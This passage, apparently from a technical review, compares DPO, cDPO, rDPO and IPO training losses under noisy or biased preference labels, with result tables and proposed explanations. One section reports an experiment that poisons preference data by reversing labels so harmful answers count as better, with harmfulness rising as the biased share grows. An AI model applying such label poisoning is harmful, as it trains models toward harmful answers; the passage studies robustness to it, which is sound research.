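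rDPO is ahead of cDPO by 23 and 29 points, far more than the standard error of about 4 points for 150 prompts. Its answers are also the longest, and cDPO's are shorter than DPO's. This agrees with the limits of the two losses, since rDPO enlarges every preference in the labels, including the bias towards length, while cDPO shrinks them all. GPT-4 may have preferred rDPO's answers partly for their length, but length can't explain everything. At 30% bias, IPO's answers were shorter than DPO's and won more often.

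Afzali and colleagues also tested a bias towards harmful answers. They reversed labels on Anthropic's data so that the more harmful answer counted as better, and a separate reward model scored how harmful the trained models' answers were. Lower scores are better:

| Loss | 5% biased | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.51 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| cDPO | 3.76 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| rDPO | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.96 |

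rDPO is the least harmful of the three at 5%, but its score rises with the biased share, and at 15% it is the most harmful. In this test, the judge measures the trait that the wrong labels teach, so strengthening the learned preferences makes the score worse. Afzali and colleagues also combined the two biases, adding a set of biased pairs for each that was 10% of the size of the helpfulness data. The harmfulness scores were then almost equal, at 2.49 for rDPO, 2.60 for DPO and 2.62 for cDPO.

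### Original labels with an unknown flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without adding any flips. They trained GPT-2-large with ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model trained with 0.1 ordered the most test pairs correctly. They then trained cDPO with ε = 0.1 without searching for its best value separately. They also used 0.1 for both methods with Llama-2-7B.

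The judge compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. It was Llama-2-13B-chat for the GPT-2 models and GPT-4 for the Llama models. The results are improvements in win rate over the starting model, in percent:

| Loss | GPT-2-large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

The order matches the tests with random flips, but the differences may rest on few comparisons. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts or whether the improvements are percentage points or relative gains. To two decimals, the Llama figures equal 76/166 for DPO, 65/166 for cDPO and 85/166 for rDPO, so the base was probably 166, either the number of prompts or the number of comparisons that the starting model won. Either way, rDPO won nine more comparisons than DPO and 20 more than cDPO. With 166 prompts, the standard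 error of such a difference is about nine, so rDPO's lead over DPO could easily be chance.

The search also favoured rDPO, since cDPO might have done better at another ε. cDPO approaches plain DPO as ε falls, so a smaller value would probably have narrowed the gap. The best ε for rDPO was the smallest one tested, so its optimum could be lower.

Setting ε to 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% of the labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found between 20% and 40% noise in preference data, but that noise includes ambiguous preferences. The best ε for a limited dataset also tends to be below the true flip rate.

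A comparison from 2026 also mostly favours rDPO. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, study how to choose among several answers that a model has already written. They include models trained with cDPO and rDPO as baselines, but not plain DPO. Each model wrote several answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest estimated reward went forward. The table gives the mean reward of those answers, and the last row gives the mean of human ratings on the MT-Bench prompts:

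| Model and test set | Starting model | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 4.53 | 5.88 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.52 | 5.86 | 11.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 4.09 | 8.61 | 8.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.29 | 5.30 | 5.77 |
| Human ratings, MT-Bench | 7.56 | 7.80 | 8.17 |

rDPO has the higher reward in three of the four automatic tests. Its score of 11.62 is about twice cDPO's, although the answers are about equally long (316 and 309 tokens). It may reflect a quirk of the reward model. The human ratings are better evidence, and there rDPO's lead over cDPO is larger than cDPO's lead over the starting model. On the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed most, the ratings were 8.25 for rDPO and 7.96 for cDPO. Without plain DPO in the comparison, the results don't show whether cDPO made the models worse than DPO would have.

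Cho and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, but their "rDPO" may be a different method with the same name. It scored above cDPO in 14 of 21 comparisons and above plain DPO in only seven. Their results also show that the choice of judge can change which method wins. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their rDPO's win rate against DPO on the Vicuna prompts was 55.0% with a reward model as judge and 48.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, it was 48.8% with the reward model and 51.0% with Claude.

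### Why the ranking changes

In Luo and colleagues' simulation, rDPO corrected the size of the weights but not their direction when flips were uneven. Together with the accuracy pattern in Xu and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that uneven flips bias the direction of preferences. This bias may explain why cDPO wins more often on UltraFeedback, but that is still conjecture, and the models also learned the reversed labels on HH_Golden, where rDPO usually won.

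The difference between the two datasets may come from how DPO weights labels. In HH_Golden, the preferred answers share a style that the model can learn from any pair. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed and the model has learned this style with a margin of 3. Under plain DPO, a correct label then has a weight of 0.05 and a reversed one 0.95. Nine correct labels have a total weight of 0.43, less than the single reversed label, so the learned preference weakens. With ε = 0.1, rDPO adds 0.125 to every weight. The nine correct labels then total 1.55 and the reversed label has 1.08, so the preference keeps growing. This would explain why rDPO does so well at 10% flips and why its advantage fades as reversed labels become common. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the actual ε in those runs is unknown.

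A larger margin can help or hurt, depending on the judge and on β. In Afzali and colleagues' tests, rDPO's stronger preferences came with a much higher win rate in the length test, but also with more harmful answers when 15% of labels favoured harm. This supports the idea that the judge matters, although the training data also differed. Xu and colleagues instructed their judge to give harmlessness the highest priority, but UltraFeedback's labels rate answers to general questions and instructions. A model that follows those labels more strongly won't necessarily do better with that judge.

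The role of β is untested in these experiments. At a low β, plain DPO may already move the model as far as is useful, in which case rDPO's extra push takes it too far. At a high β, the same push may make up for plain DPO moving the model too little. rDPO's low win rate on unflipped HH_Golden is consistent with it going too far. A test would tune β separately for each loss, but Xu and colleagues don't report the value they used.

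Accuracy and win rate can also rank the same models differently, even without noise. In a constructed example from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), a model with a DPO loss of 0.51 wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while a model with a worse loss of 0.78 wins 67%. The loss measures how well a model predicts preferences between answers, but the win rate depends on which answers it tends to write.

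Uneven flips may also explain a strange result on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO orders only 52% of clean pairs correctly, yet it beats the starting model in 64% of comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' data, the estimated flip probability rises with the average length of the two answers, so the labels on pairs of short answers are mostly correct. If a small model like Pythia-1B mainly writes short answers, it could improve on those while ordering pairs of long answers the wrong way round. Accuracy split by answer length would test this, but Xu and colleagues report only the overall average.
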